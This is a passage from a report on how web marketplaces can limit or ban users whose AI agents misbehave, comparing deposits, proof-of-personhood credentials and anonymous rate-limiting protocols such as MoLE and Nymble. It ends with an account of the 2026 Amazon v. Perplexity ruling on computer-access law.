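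Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee can exclude poor users without deterring rich ones. In their example, a wealthy player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor player does, so a fee large enough to deter the wealthy player would keep out the poor one. Deposits have a milder version of this problem, since users must still have the $30 to put down. The marketplace could reduce it by requiring a deposit only from users whose agents write to strangers. Other users' agents could then search and buy without one.

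A payment card is a less intrusive check than a passport, and many buyers have already given the marketplace their card details, but a banned user would find a government document much harder to replace. Friedman and Resnick object that some communities, such as support groups for people with AIDS, can't function without anonymity. Camera buyers have less need for it, but collecting a million passports would still create a greater danger than the unwanted messages it was meant to prevent.

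Vouching doesn't require documents, but Douceur's proof applies to it too. If a site admits anyone whom three members recommend, anyone who controls three accounts can admit as many more as they like. The marketplace could limit each member to two recommendations a year and cut a sponsor's message allowance if the newcomer sent spam. Sponsors would then choose more carefully, but people who knew nobody on the site would find it harder to join.

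### Proof of a unique human

Ford and Strauss, of MIT, argue that online misconduct usually goes unpunished because identities are disposable, not because users are anonymous. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one online persona. Friedman and Resnick had earlier suggested "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers", which an intermediary would issue to each person at most once per online community. *Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) developed the version that current discussions of AI start from, a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one.

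World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has built the best-known system of this kind. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises, which are different in everyone. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), World encrypts the record so that the company can't read it, and the person later proves their identity with an app and a phone camera.

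AgentKit, World's developer toolkit, lets a verified person pass this proof to their agents. By mid-2026 it worked with agents that people run themselves, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses AgentKit to offer free searches, according to its *World AgentKit*.

1. The user registers the agent's wallet, a cryptographic key that can also hold digital money, in a public register called AgentBook. The user confirms this in World's app.
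2. The agent sends Exa a search without an account. Exa replies that payment is required, but includes a challenge for agents with a human behind them.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet and sends the request again.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the human.
5. If that human has free searches left, Exa answers. Otherwise, the agent has to pay.

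Exa gives each human 100 free searches a month and a separate 100 requests for page contents. All of a person's agents share these allowances, as they do on GitHub. But Exa uses the limits only to ration a free offer, and anyone who runs out can pay for more. A ban would give people a much stronger motive to get around the check.

Other companies also use World's proof mainly to grant something extra. Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, reserves its "verified" browsers for agents with a human behind them. In October 2026, World announced that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting its technology. Nusca reports that Zoom will show a badge beside verified people on video calls. World also launched tools for banks that month, including verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

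Few people could meet a strict requirement. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported in July that more than 39 million people had joined and that an Orb had verified more than 18 million of them, about one person in 450 worldwide. Growth has been slow, since Biometric Update reported over 17 million verified people in February. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are unique, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

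People may also lend or sell the use of their credentials, so the price of a new identity becomes whatever another person would charge. If someone accepted $20, the dealer could return for $30 including probation and still profit from the spam. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend an identity. World's history gives some reason to doubt this. It attracted many users by paying them in its own digital currency, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks*, and someone who enrolled for money might lend the credential for money. They would probably ask for much more than $20 if they also needed it for their bank, so bans should become harder to evade as more services rely on the credential. Losing it through a mistaken ban would also do more damage.

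A marketplace that accepted only World's proof would also make one company the gatekeeper. Friedman and Resnick recognised that whoever issued their identifiers would be a monopolist, because competing issuers would have to share information about who already had one. They suggested auctioning the role and auditing the winner. A marketplace could more simply accept a proof from World, a payment card or a deposit, so that nobody would have to scan their eyes to use it. A banned user might then be able to return once or twice, but that would be much less harmful than returning every night.

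### Lists of banned users

Even if the dealer can't return to one marketplace, the next one may not know about the ban. Platforms could prevent this by sharing lists of the people they have banned. Friedman and Resnick discuss the same choice when they ask whether a single identifier should cover one category of eBay auctions, all of eBay, or every auction site. Wider coverage gives each site more history to judge from, and a bad reputation follows the person to more places, but it also connects activities that people want to keep apart. Their example is a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather not use the same name for both.

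Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. Suppose ten marketplaces each wrongly ban one honest user in 1,000 every year. Someone who trades on all ten has about a 1% chance each year of losing access to one of them. If the marketplaces automatically copied one another's bans, that person would have the same chance of losing access to all ten.

The marketplaces could wait until two of them had independently banned someone before excluding that person from all ten. If their errors were unrelated, the risk of a wrongful exclusion from all ten would fall to about one in 22,000. But the errors would often be related, because if one detector misclassifies assistive software as a bot, the others may too.

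The case for platforms sharing ban records is strongest for conduct that would be dangerous on any platform, such as paying with stolen card details, and weak for breaches of one platform's own rules. Google's suspensions of OpenClaw users, for example, are no evidence of how those people would treat sellers on a marketplace. Each entry should therefore state what the person did and when the entry expires, and a successful appeal should remove it everywhere. A platform that receives an entry could set a lower message limit or require a deposit, and refuse the person only after looking at the evidence itself.

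### What should a ban follow, and for how long?

A platform can ban a particular configuration of an agent, meaning its software, instructions and permissions. This works when the problem is a product defect, but it won't deter a user who can change the instructions for free. Leibo and colleagues argue that anything a society wants to hold responsible needs a stable "address", which people have through their bodies and official documents. A configuration has no such address, and an account provides one only until its owner abandons it.

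For most offences, sanctioning the account is enough, because most users value their accounts. Banning the person makes sense when the abuse is deliberate and serious and the person has already replaced an account or is likely to. Cryptographic credentials may let a platform enforce such a ban without learning the person's name. If the platform instead identifies people by payment card or home address, it will also shut out a partner who shares that card or address.

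A sanction can be much shorter if people can't escape it by opening a new account. In Friedman and Resnick's model, one round of punishment was enough when players couldn't change their names. Suppose access to the marketplace is worth $20 a week to the dealer. A three-week suspension that follows the dealer to any new account costs $60, which is more than the $40 gain from spam, while a permanent ban on a disposable account costs only $12. If the marketplace caught half the spam, the suspension would have to last more than four weeks.

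Some people won't change their behavior after any suspension. A thief who steals $1,000 at a time will return when the suspension ends, so the marketplace needs a long ban to protect other users. It could still let the person apply to return after a year or two, since a ban on a human otherwise lasts for life and the evidence may have been wrong.

Identities that are easy to create also protect people from platforms' mistakes. A user who was wrongly banned may find it quicker to open a new account than to appeal. A ban tied to a person's irises or passport removes that option, so a platform that leaves appeals unanswered should not impose such bans until it has people to review the appeals.

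## Can a platform limit or ban a user without learning who they are?

A platform seems to need a record of Alice to sanction her across all her agents. The marketplace has to recognise five agents as hers to count their requests together, and it can then also list every page they opened. It already has such a record because she logs in. The conflict with her privacy is greater on sites she visits without an account, where an identifier would create a record that didn't exist before. Sites that shared the identifier could also combine their records.

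Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes sites that already make first-time visitors give up some privacy by asking for an email address or a login. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says this is happening because browsers now hide many of the signals that sites used to tell visitors apart, and because bots solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop them, faster than people do. It argues that bots do harm by working beyond human scale, so a site only needs to know that each visitor is within a limit. This is right about floods of requests, but a limit doesn't stop a thief who needs only one payment.

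A site can limit a user with anonymous credentials, which prove that the holder belongs to an approved group without revealing who the holder is. Banning a user is harder, because the site has to block one member of the group without knowing who that member is.

### How Anonymous Bot Authentication works

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to limit automated visitors without identifying them. In its design, the client is the bot or agent that wants access, an anchor vets clients, and a moderator sets limits for a site. The site can act as its own moderator.

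1. The client registers with an anchor, which checks it against a published policy. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor issues an endorsement, a signed digital statement that the client passed the check. The client can use it at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to a site, the client sends the moderator a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the moderator never sees the endorsement itself.
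4. The proof comes with a nullifier, a code that stays the same for one endorsement, one site and one period of time. If the moderator has seen the code before, it refuses the claim.
5. If the code is new, the moderator issues a credential with a usage limit.
6. The client presents the credential with each request until it reaches the limit.

The nullifier can be written as

*n* = *F*(*s*, site, period),

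where *s* is a secret tied to the endorsement and *F* is a function that scrambles its inputs. Nobody without *s* can tell whether two codes came from the same secret. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the client computed the code correctly, so Alice can't invent a new one when she wants a second credential. The table shows how this might work, with invented codes and a period of one day.

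| Alice's claim | Nullifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, Monday | 7f3a | The marketplace issues a credential |
| Marketplace, Monday again | 7f3a | The marketplace refuses |
| Marketplace, Tuesday | c21e | The marketplace issues a new credential |
| Bookshop, Monday | 90bd | The bookshop issues a credential |

If the marketplace and the bookshop compared their lists, they would find no code in common, provided the nullifier includes the site's identity. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the protocol they build on doesn't appear to include it, so this detail still needs work. Without the site's identity, Alice would produce the same code at both sites on Monday, and the two could recognise her as one client.

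The client could in principle send a zero-knowledge proof with every request instead of using the credential, but these general-purpose proofs take a lot of computing. The credential lets the client prove its endorsement once and afterwards use a check that needs less.

### Five agents and 200 requests

Suppose the marketplace lets people read listings without an account and gives each client a credential worth 200 requests a day. Alice counts as one client, and a small program on her computer holds the credential for all five agents. Rescorla and Barnes use Anonymous Credit Tokens for this kind of credential. The scheme works like a prepaid card whose balance only the holder can see. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies how the holder spends from that balance.

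1. Alice's search agent wants to open a listing, so the program offers one credit. It reveals the card's one-time serial number and proves that the card holds at least one credit.
2. The marketplace checks that it has never seen this serial number.
3. It serves the page and signs a replacement card worth 199 credits. The replacement has a new serial number, which the marketplace can't see until Alice spends from it.

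By the evening, the search agent may have used 120 credits, the messaging agent 40, the delivery tracker 20, the sales agent 15 and the payment agent 5. That uses up the day's 200 credits, so all five agents have to stop until the next day. A sixth agent would have drawn on the same 200 credits. The marketplace can't tell from the credentials alone whether these requests came from one client or 200 different clients.

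Alice's five agents have to take turns, because each card works only once and the next agent needs the replacement. Cloudflare notes that clients can't present these credentials several times at once. If each exchange takes a quarter of a second, they can make four requests a second in total, whereas five separate cards would allow 20.

If the marketplace gave Alice 200 separate single-use tokens, she could avoid the queue by handing 40 to each agent. But a site can't revoke such tokens after issuing them, so an agent that misbehaved could still use its remaining tokens. With a single card, the marketplace can cancel the whole balance by refusing to return a replacement. Alice can't claim another card that day because her nullifier would repeat. She can claim one the next day, so this is a suspension of at most one period rather than a ban.

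The marketplace can also deduct credits according to how a client behaves. It might take five credits for each request, then return four if the request looks ordinary and none if it looks like bulk copying. With 200 credits, a client that copied in bulk would have to stop after 40 requests, while an ordinary one could make 196.

These checks take computing time. In Cloudflare's 2025 tests, a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check a card and sign its replacement, compared with 0.06 milliseconds to check one of the simpler single-use tokens. At that speed, one processor core could handle about 560 requests a second. That is fast enough for messages or searches, but the operator of a busy site might not want to run the check for every image on a page.

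### What the site gives up

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site can't use their system to keep a list of blocked or allowed clients, audit what a client did, or build a reputation for a client. The site can refuse all of an anchor's clients, and it can leave the vetting of individuals to the anchor. They designed it this way because they want to limit the damage bots do without making it easy for sites to discriminate against particular bots.

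A site also can't give different limits to clients of the same anchor. If Alice's card started with 300 credits and everyone else's with 200, a site could use the difference to pick her out. A camera dealer who needs 5,000 requests a day would have to find an anchor with a separate policy for dealers. If only 12 dealers used that anchor, a site would know that each of their requests came from one of those 12.

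Users can also get around the limit by sharing endorsements. Suppose Alice uses only the marketplace and Bob uses only the bookshop. If they lend each other their endorsements, each can make 400 requests a day, and neither site receives the same endorsement twice. An anchor that registers clients cheaply creates a bigger problem. If it accepted any domain name and a name cost $10, someone could spend $100 on ten names and make 2,000 requests a day. Rescorla and Barnes mention both weaknesses, and add that sites would find it harder to spot patterns such as credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. They describe their draft as work in progress that hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

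Even if an agent is anonymous, the site still receives its IP address and the technical characteristics of its browser. If all of Alice's agents connect from her home, the marketplace may be able to link their requests.

### When the anchor vets people

Anonymous Bot Authentication sets limits per client, and a client isn't necessarily one person. If Provider A registered as a single client, thousands of its customers would share one allowance. The marketplace also couldn't tell that a request came from Provider A, as it can with Web Bot Auth.

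If the anchor instead vets people and gives each person one endorsement, Alice's limit covers all her agents, whichever companies run them, without affecting those companies' other customers. The anchor could check that each person is a unique human, or it could rely on something less intrusive that is hard to obtain in bulk. Mozilla suggests phone numbers, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing. For example, a VPN company could vouch for its subscribers, so that sites could limit each subscriber separately instead of blocking them all.

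*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a general system of this kind, and Rescorla and Barnes borrowed their terms from it. It covers agents that work in or alongside a user's browser. The agent presents a credential on the user's behalf, and if the agent breaks the rules, the moderator can reduce what that credential allows. The user bears the consequences, but the site doesn't learn who they are and can't connect the agent's actions to the user's other visits.

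MoLE also hides which anchor endorsed the user. An endorsement from a particular clinic or political group would reveal something about the user. The moderator publishes a set of anchors it trusts and learns only that one of them endorsed the user. It therefore has to start everyone on the same allowance, which Mozilla expects sites to set at a level suited to the weakest anchor. The moderator can raise a user's allowance later for good behaviour, and it can't use balances to tell users apart because they are hidden from it.

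A user with endorsements from several anchors can also get several allowances. Schlesinger and colleagues put a malicious user's total at *X* × *E* requests, where *X* is the number the user can make before losing a credential and *E* is the number of endorsements they hold. If Alice had endorsements from her phone company, her VPN and her bank, she could make 600 requests a day instead of 200. A site can avoid this by trusting only one anchor, but it then shuts out everyone that anchor doesn't know, and it knows which anchor each visitor used.

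A credential of this kind doesn't distinguish Alice from her agents. If an agent uses up or loses the allowance, Alice can't browse with it either, so the marketplace can't suspend only her agents' access. Schlesinger and colleagues offer an alternative in which agents use separate anchors and credentials. The marketplace could then treat agents differently from people, but it could also refuse agents altogether more easily.

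Alice would remain anonymous to the sites but not to her agents' providers. If Provider A runs an agent on its own computers, it can see every page the agent opens. Anonymous credentials prevent each site from building a second record of Alice's activity, but they don't prevent Provider A from keeping its own.

### Banning someone without naming them

A marketplace could use nullifiers to stop a banned person from opening a new account. When Alice signs up, she would prove that an anchor has endorsed her and provide a nullifier, a code that stays the same for a year. If the marketplace banned her, it would put the code on a list, and she would produce the same code if she tried to register again, so the marketplace would never need her name. It could tell which accounts on its site belonged to the same person, but other sites would see different codes. The ban would last until the year ended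 or she obtained a second endorsement. To prevent a second endorsement, the anchor would have to keep a record of whom it had endorsed.

This doesn't work for visitors without accounts, whose visits are supposed to stay separate. The marketplace can withhold a replacement card from an anonymous visitor, but only while handling the request. If someone complains the next morning, the marketplace can't tell which card to cancel. Researchers have worked on this problem since long before people had AI agents.

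*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that lets a site block individual users of Tor, a network that hides a person's IP address by passing their traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. Some people had used Tor to vandalise Wikipedia and other sites, which responded by blocking the whole network.

1. The user connects directly to a server called the Pseudonym Manager, which turns their IP address into a pseudonym.
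2. The user takes the pseudonym through Tor to a separate server, the Nymble Manager, which never sees the address. It issues a series of tickets, each for one site and one short period.
3. The user shows the site a ticket on each visit. The tickets look unrelated.
4. If the user misbehaves, the site sends that ticket to the Nymble Manager and receives a number from which it can calculate the user's later tickets.
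5. The site refuses those tickets for the rest of a longer period, such as a day.

The site can't calculate earlier tickets, because the functions that produce them can't be reversed. A ban therefore reveals nothing about past visits, but it lets the site link any later attempts during the same period. The two managers could identify the user if they combined their records, so the user has to trust them not to. The system needs little computing, and slides on *Nymble* report that a blocklist with 500 entries took up 17 kilobytes and could be updated in less than three milliseconds, though both figures rise in proportion to the number of entries.

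Nymble is a poor fit for agents, however, because it treats each IP address as one person. Hosted agents share addresses, and spammers can easily change theirs. The system would need to tie each user to something scarcer than an IP address.

BLAC, a design from 2010, removes the trusted managers. On each visit, the user leaves a ticket computed from a secret that only they know. To ban someone, the site puts the ticket from the offending visit on a public list. Every later visitor has to prove, in zero knowledge, that their secret didn't produce any ticket on the list. A banned user can't do this, but the site still doesn't learn which visits were theirs, and nobody else holds records that could identify them.

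Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) explain in *SNARKBlock* that, under the earlier approach, the work a server does to check each visitor grows in proportion to the length of the list of banned tickets. With 10,000 banned tickets and 100 visits a second, the server would have to do a million checks a second. In SNARKBlock, the server's work grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds little work. SNARKBlock also lets several platforms block the same user without linking that user's identities on them.

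These blocklists can only admit or refuse a user. The system in *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) can also apply milder penalties after a user misbehaves.

1. Alice's software keeps a record of her standing, such as her message allowance and any strikes. Sites see only a sealed version, which she can't alter without their noticing.
2. Each time one of her agents acts, her software leaves a callback, a one-time handle through which the site can change the record later.
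3. If the site finds a violation, it posts a penalty for that callback on a public bulletin board.
4. Before an agent can act again, Alice's software has to prove that it has checked the board and applied any penalties meant for her.

Each version of the record contains a single-use code, so Alice can't reuse a copy from before the penalty. The site learns whether her record allows the next action, but not which past actions were hers. It can therefore impose graduated sanctions on anonymous users.

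If Alice's agent sent 312 unwanted messages and the marketplace posted a penalty for each, her record would collect 312 strikes for one incident. The marketplace couldn't group the messages, because it wouldn't know that one person sent them all, but it could write a rule into the record that allows at most one strike a day. Alice would also need a way to appeal, perhaps by proving that a particular callback was hers, which would give up her anonymity for that message.

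The system is far from ready for use. The code, published as *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), carries a warning that it is full of security vulnerabilities and is only for testing performance. The bans in all these designs, like other bans, fail if Alice can get a second identity.

### The standards in late 2026

In 2025, Cloudflare expected that sites would need two kinds of credential to manage agents: Anonymous Credit Tokens and the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC). A client can present an ARC many times at once, up to a fixed limit, so Alice's five agents could have worked at the same time. But a site couldn't revoke an ARC, so Cloudflare proposed combining the two kinds of credential.

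The IETF group responsible for ARC abandoned it on 22 July 2026. According to the history of the draft by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, the group couldn't find an attractive version that would keep visits unlinkable against quantum computers. Someone could record the messages that agents exchange with sites today and later use a quantum computer to link those from the same person. The group decided to look for alternatives that avoid this risk, and the draft expired in September.

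Anonymous Credit Tokens don't have that weakness. Schlesinger and Katz state that no amount of computing power can link a holder's transactions, although a quantum computer might still let someone forge credits. The scheme has no formal standing at the IETF. It was an individual proposal, and the February 2026 version was due to expire on 17 August.

MoLE is newer and has more backing. It grew out of a workshop that Cloudflare hosted in London in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reported that the participants regarded AI agents in the browser as user agents, like browsers themselves, and so counted them among the visitors the system should help. People at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare wrote the July drafts. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, but the drafts were still individual proposals in the summer, and important parts were missing. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier,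 2026) does not settle how a site's penalties would translate into credits, and its plan for measuring how much abuse comes through each anchor is only a drafting note. Without such a measure, a site can't tell which anchor is endorsing spammers, because MoLE hides the anchor from it.

So in late 2026, none of these designs was a finished standard that a marketplace could adopt. Privacy Pass, the older system of single-use tokens, is a standard, and Apple has used a version of it since 2022. But that version works only on devices that their manufacturer vouches for, and sites can't revoke the tokens.

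### Should agents have to give a name?

Many site operators want to know whom they are dealing with. According to the Web Bot Auth working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action*, sites want to identify automated visitors so they can manage their resources, decide who gets access and offer different levels of service, and both sites and bots want protection against impostors. Amazon complained that Muse did not disclose which company ran it, and an anonymous credential would not have resolved that complaint. A bank investigating a theft would also want to know what an agent did on earlier visits, which unlinkable credentials are meant to hide.

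Rescorla and Barnes are more worried about what sites would do with the names. A shop could block bots that compare its prices with its rivals' prices. A housing or employment site could block researchers who check it for discrimination, and a government site could block people who track police activity. These bots can all work without causing much traffic or breaking a reasonable rule. If they share an anchor with bots the site wants to admit, the site can't single them out by their credentials.

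Anonymity discourages a site from discriminating, because the site would lose welcome visitors too, but it doesn't oblige the site to admit anyone. A shop can still refuse every agent, or set a limit so low that comparing prices takes a week. It can also stop accepting an anchor that vouches for too many bots the shop dislikes.

Anonymous systems can also make the web less open if only a few companies can vouch for visitors. Google proposed in effect to let device makers certify a visitor's browser, then abandoned the plan in 2023. Mozilla objects that sites could have refused any browser not on an approved list, making it almost impossible to launch a new one. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare has proposed testing whether such systems let people anywhere in the world build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still get access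 to the web. Cloudflare thinks developers should stop work on any system that can't guarantee this.

MoLE lets each site choose its own moderator and each moderator choose its anchors, which makes a single gatekeeper less likely. But a moderator that covers more sites sees more behaviour and can limit abuse more effectively, so the largest moderators will tend to grow. Bad behaviour on one site would reduce a visitor's access on every site with the same moderator, which Mozilla presents as an advantage. A mistaken penalty would also reduce access on all those sites, much as it would if platforms automatically copied one another's bans.

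The case for anonymity is strongest when an agent only reads public pages. A person can usually read these without giving a name, and the site mainly needs protection from excessive traffic, which a usage limit provides. The case is weaker when an agent writes to strangers or moves money, because even a few such actions can do harm, and the people affected may need a way to trace them. A marketplace could reasonably accept anonymous credentials for searches and require an account for messages and payments.

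The table compares what a site could enforce with each design and what would remain hidden.

| Design | What the site can enforce | What stays hidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | A usage limit for each client; exclusion until the current period ends | Which of the anchor's clients is visiting, and which visits belong together | No blocklists or audits; cheap registration defeats the limit |
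| MoLE with a user's own credential | A limit shared by the user's agents, which rises or falls with behaviour | The user, the anchor, the remaining balance and the links between visits | Agents take turns; extra endorsements multiply the limit |
| ARC | A fixed usage limit, even when several agents work at once | The user and the links between visits, until quantum computers can reveal them | No revocation; abandoned in July 2026 |
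| Year-long nullifier at sign-up | A ban on new accounts for up to a year | The user's name and accounts on other sites | The site can link the user's accounts with one another |
| Nymble | A block for the rest of a period, such as a day | The user's IP address and all visits before the complaint | Two managers could identify users together; shared addresses |
| BLAC and SNARKBlock | A lasting ban, even after a late complaint | The user and all visits, before and after the ban | Heavy computing in BLAC, less in SNARKBlock; no milder penalties |
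| zk-promises | Strikes, lower limits and bans after a late complaint | The user, past actions and the links between them | Experimental code that is unsafe to deploy |

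## When may a platform lawfully shut out a user's agent, and should users have a right to send one?

In the United States, a platform may lawfully refuse most users' agents. No federal law gives people a general right to send one, so a marketplace can forbid a user's agents in its terms or block them with software. It is less clear when a platform can also sue the company that supplies the agent. The leading case is Amazon v. Perplexity, in which a federal appeals court decided in August 2026 that the customer, not the agent's provider, accesses Amazon's computers.

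### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own machine. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes how it works.

1. The user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
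3. The servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in Comet's User-Agent string. Identifying it would have allowed Amazon to block it. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused it of evading identification and of claiming broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained that Comet gave shoppers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied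 that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

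On 9 March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The judge found that Amazon would probably win because it had refused permission, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal.

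On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. They found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission. They reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The law also punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". They therefore treated the user as the one who had entered Amazon's store, with the Assistant's help.

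The judges added that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused (the rule of lenity). The same words define the crime and the civil claim. If Perplexity had entered illegally, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The evidence of a security risk was limited. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

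### Why the earlier cases did not decide this one

The district judge had relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that brought a person's social-network accounts together. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts and caused promotional messages to go out to their friends. It continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet address.

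The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to fetch jewellery from a bank's safe-deposit box but arrives with a shotgun. The bank can eject that person and ban them from returning, despite the friend's permission.

If the same reasoning applied to Comet, a letter from Amazon would override every customer's consent. The 2026 judges avoided that result without rejecting the older decision. They pointed out that that decision was mostly about authorisation and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. Cooley explains that the facts also differed, because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

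The table compares the main cases on computer access.

| Case | What happened | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | A company used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop | The company was liable |
| Van Buren v. United States (2021) | A police officer searched a database he was allowed to use, but for an improper purpose | He did not exceed his authorised access |
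| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | A company copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk | The copying was probably not "without authorization" |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users | The later version of the extension did not access Meta's servers |
| Amazon v. Perplexity (2026) | A browser's agent shopped in users' accounts after Amazon refused permission | The users, not the company, probably accessed Amazon |

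The Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, because it clicks and buys as well as reading what arrives. The distinction between Perplexity and Power Ventures therefore rests mainly on where the software runs. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, concludes that a provider whose servers contact a platform directly might get a different result. Another law firm's alert, from WSGR Data Advisor, advises providers to avoid such connections.

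Muse would therefore be harder to defend than Comet, even though the two agents do much the same thing for a customer. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, and if Meta's computers contact Amazon, Amazon can argue that Meta has accessed its store the way Power Ventures accessed Facebook.

Providers now have a legal reason to build agents that work inside the user's own browser, which are the hardest for platforms to tell apart from the user. A hosted agent that signs its requests is easier to identify and limit, but its provider takes a greater legal risk.

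The ruling is also limited to the two computer-access laws and to a prediction about who will win on the evidence so far. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and Cooley notes that an agent with more autonomy might also change the answer.

Civil-liberties groups still welcomed the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called its conclusion right both legally and technically. Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, had joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had also filed a brief, stressing the benefit to journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study platforms. These groups have long worried that a broad reading of the CFAA would let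 a company make it a crime to break its rules, and their support for the ruling doesn't depend on what they think of shopping agents.

### What platforms can still do to users

The court's decision that the user is the one accessing the store also makes the user the obvious person to hold responsible. The court says in a footnote that the ruling leaves Amazon free to "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users." Amazon can therefore forbid its customers to use agents and close the accounts of those who disobey. The decision does not require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon can keep trying to detect and block Comet.

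Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, suggests in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that Amazon might sue Perplexity's users for breaking its terms, or even under the computer-access laws. He sees problems both with holding users liable and with not doing so. If websites can create legal duties by writing terms, people may break them without knowing, since hardly anyone checks for permission before visiting a site. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and server owners need some legal power to keep out attackers.

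Amazon is unlikely to sue an ordinary shopper, because it would have trouble proving a loss large enough to justify the cost of going to court. Closing the account costs Amazon almost nothing and can hurt the customer much more. The marketplace is in the same position with Alice. Its contract with her is a good legal basis for limiting her agents' messages, but it may also let the marketplace ban her for connecting a parcel tracker. The proportionality test requires considering whether a milder measure would have worked, but US contract law seldom does.

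Computer-access law could become relevant again if the marketplace banned Alice personally and she sent an agent back in. The user in Amazon v. Perplexity was a customer in good standing, but a banned user has individually lost the platform's permission, much as Power Ventures did. The finding that it is the user who enters the store would then count against her. The Ninth Circuit did not consider such a case, and its concern about making criminals of ordinary shoppers would still be a reason for caution.

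hiQ v. LinkedIn shows that a company can win the argument about hacking on appeal and still lose the case. Ropes & Gray recounts that the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon seems to be taking a similar route. It first petitioned the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, on 18 August according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's objection that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The Software & Information Industry Association supported the petition, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left it unclear when a provider is responsible for its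 agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

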